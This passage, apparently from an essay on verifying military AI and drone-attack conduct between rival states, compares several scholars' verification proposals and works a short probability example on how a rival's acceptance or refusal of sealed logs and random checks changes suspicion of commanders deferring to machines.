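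Lin and Altmann disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lin is right that inspectors can't confirm a limit on what a rival's AI is capable of. Altmann's records cover only what people did in a particular attack, which is easier to check. Kallenborn would also check after the event but relies less on the rival's consent. He would combine reaction speed, the number of drones in an attack, captured hardware, intercepted orders and published policy. Analysts would have to allow for shared causes among these, as in the worked estimate.

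Proposing sealed logs and random checks can be useful even if the rival is likely to refuse. Suppose 30 per cent of governments with careful headquarters would accept them, compared with 10 per cent of those with deferential ones. Most would refuse in either case, so a refusal raises a 30 per cent suspicion of deference only to 36 per cent. Acceptance would lower it to 12.5 per cent, even before any inspection. That is a larger drop than five quiet years would produce with a 10 per cent chance of detection each year.
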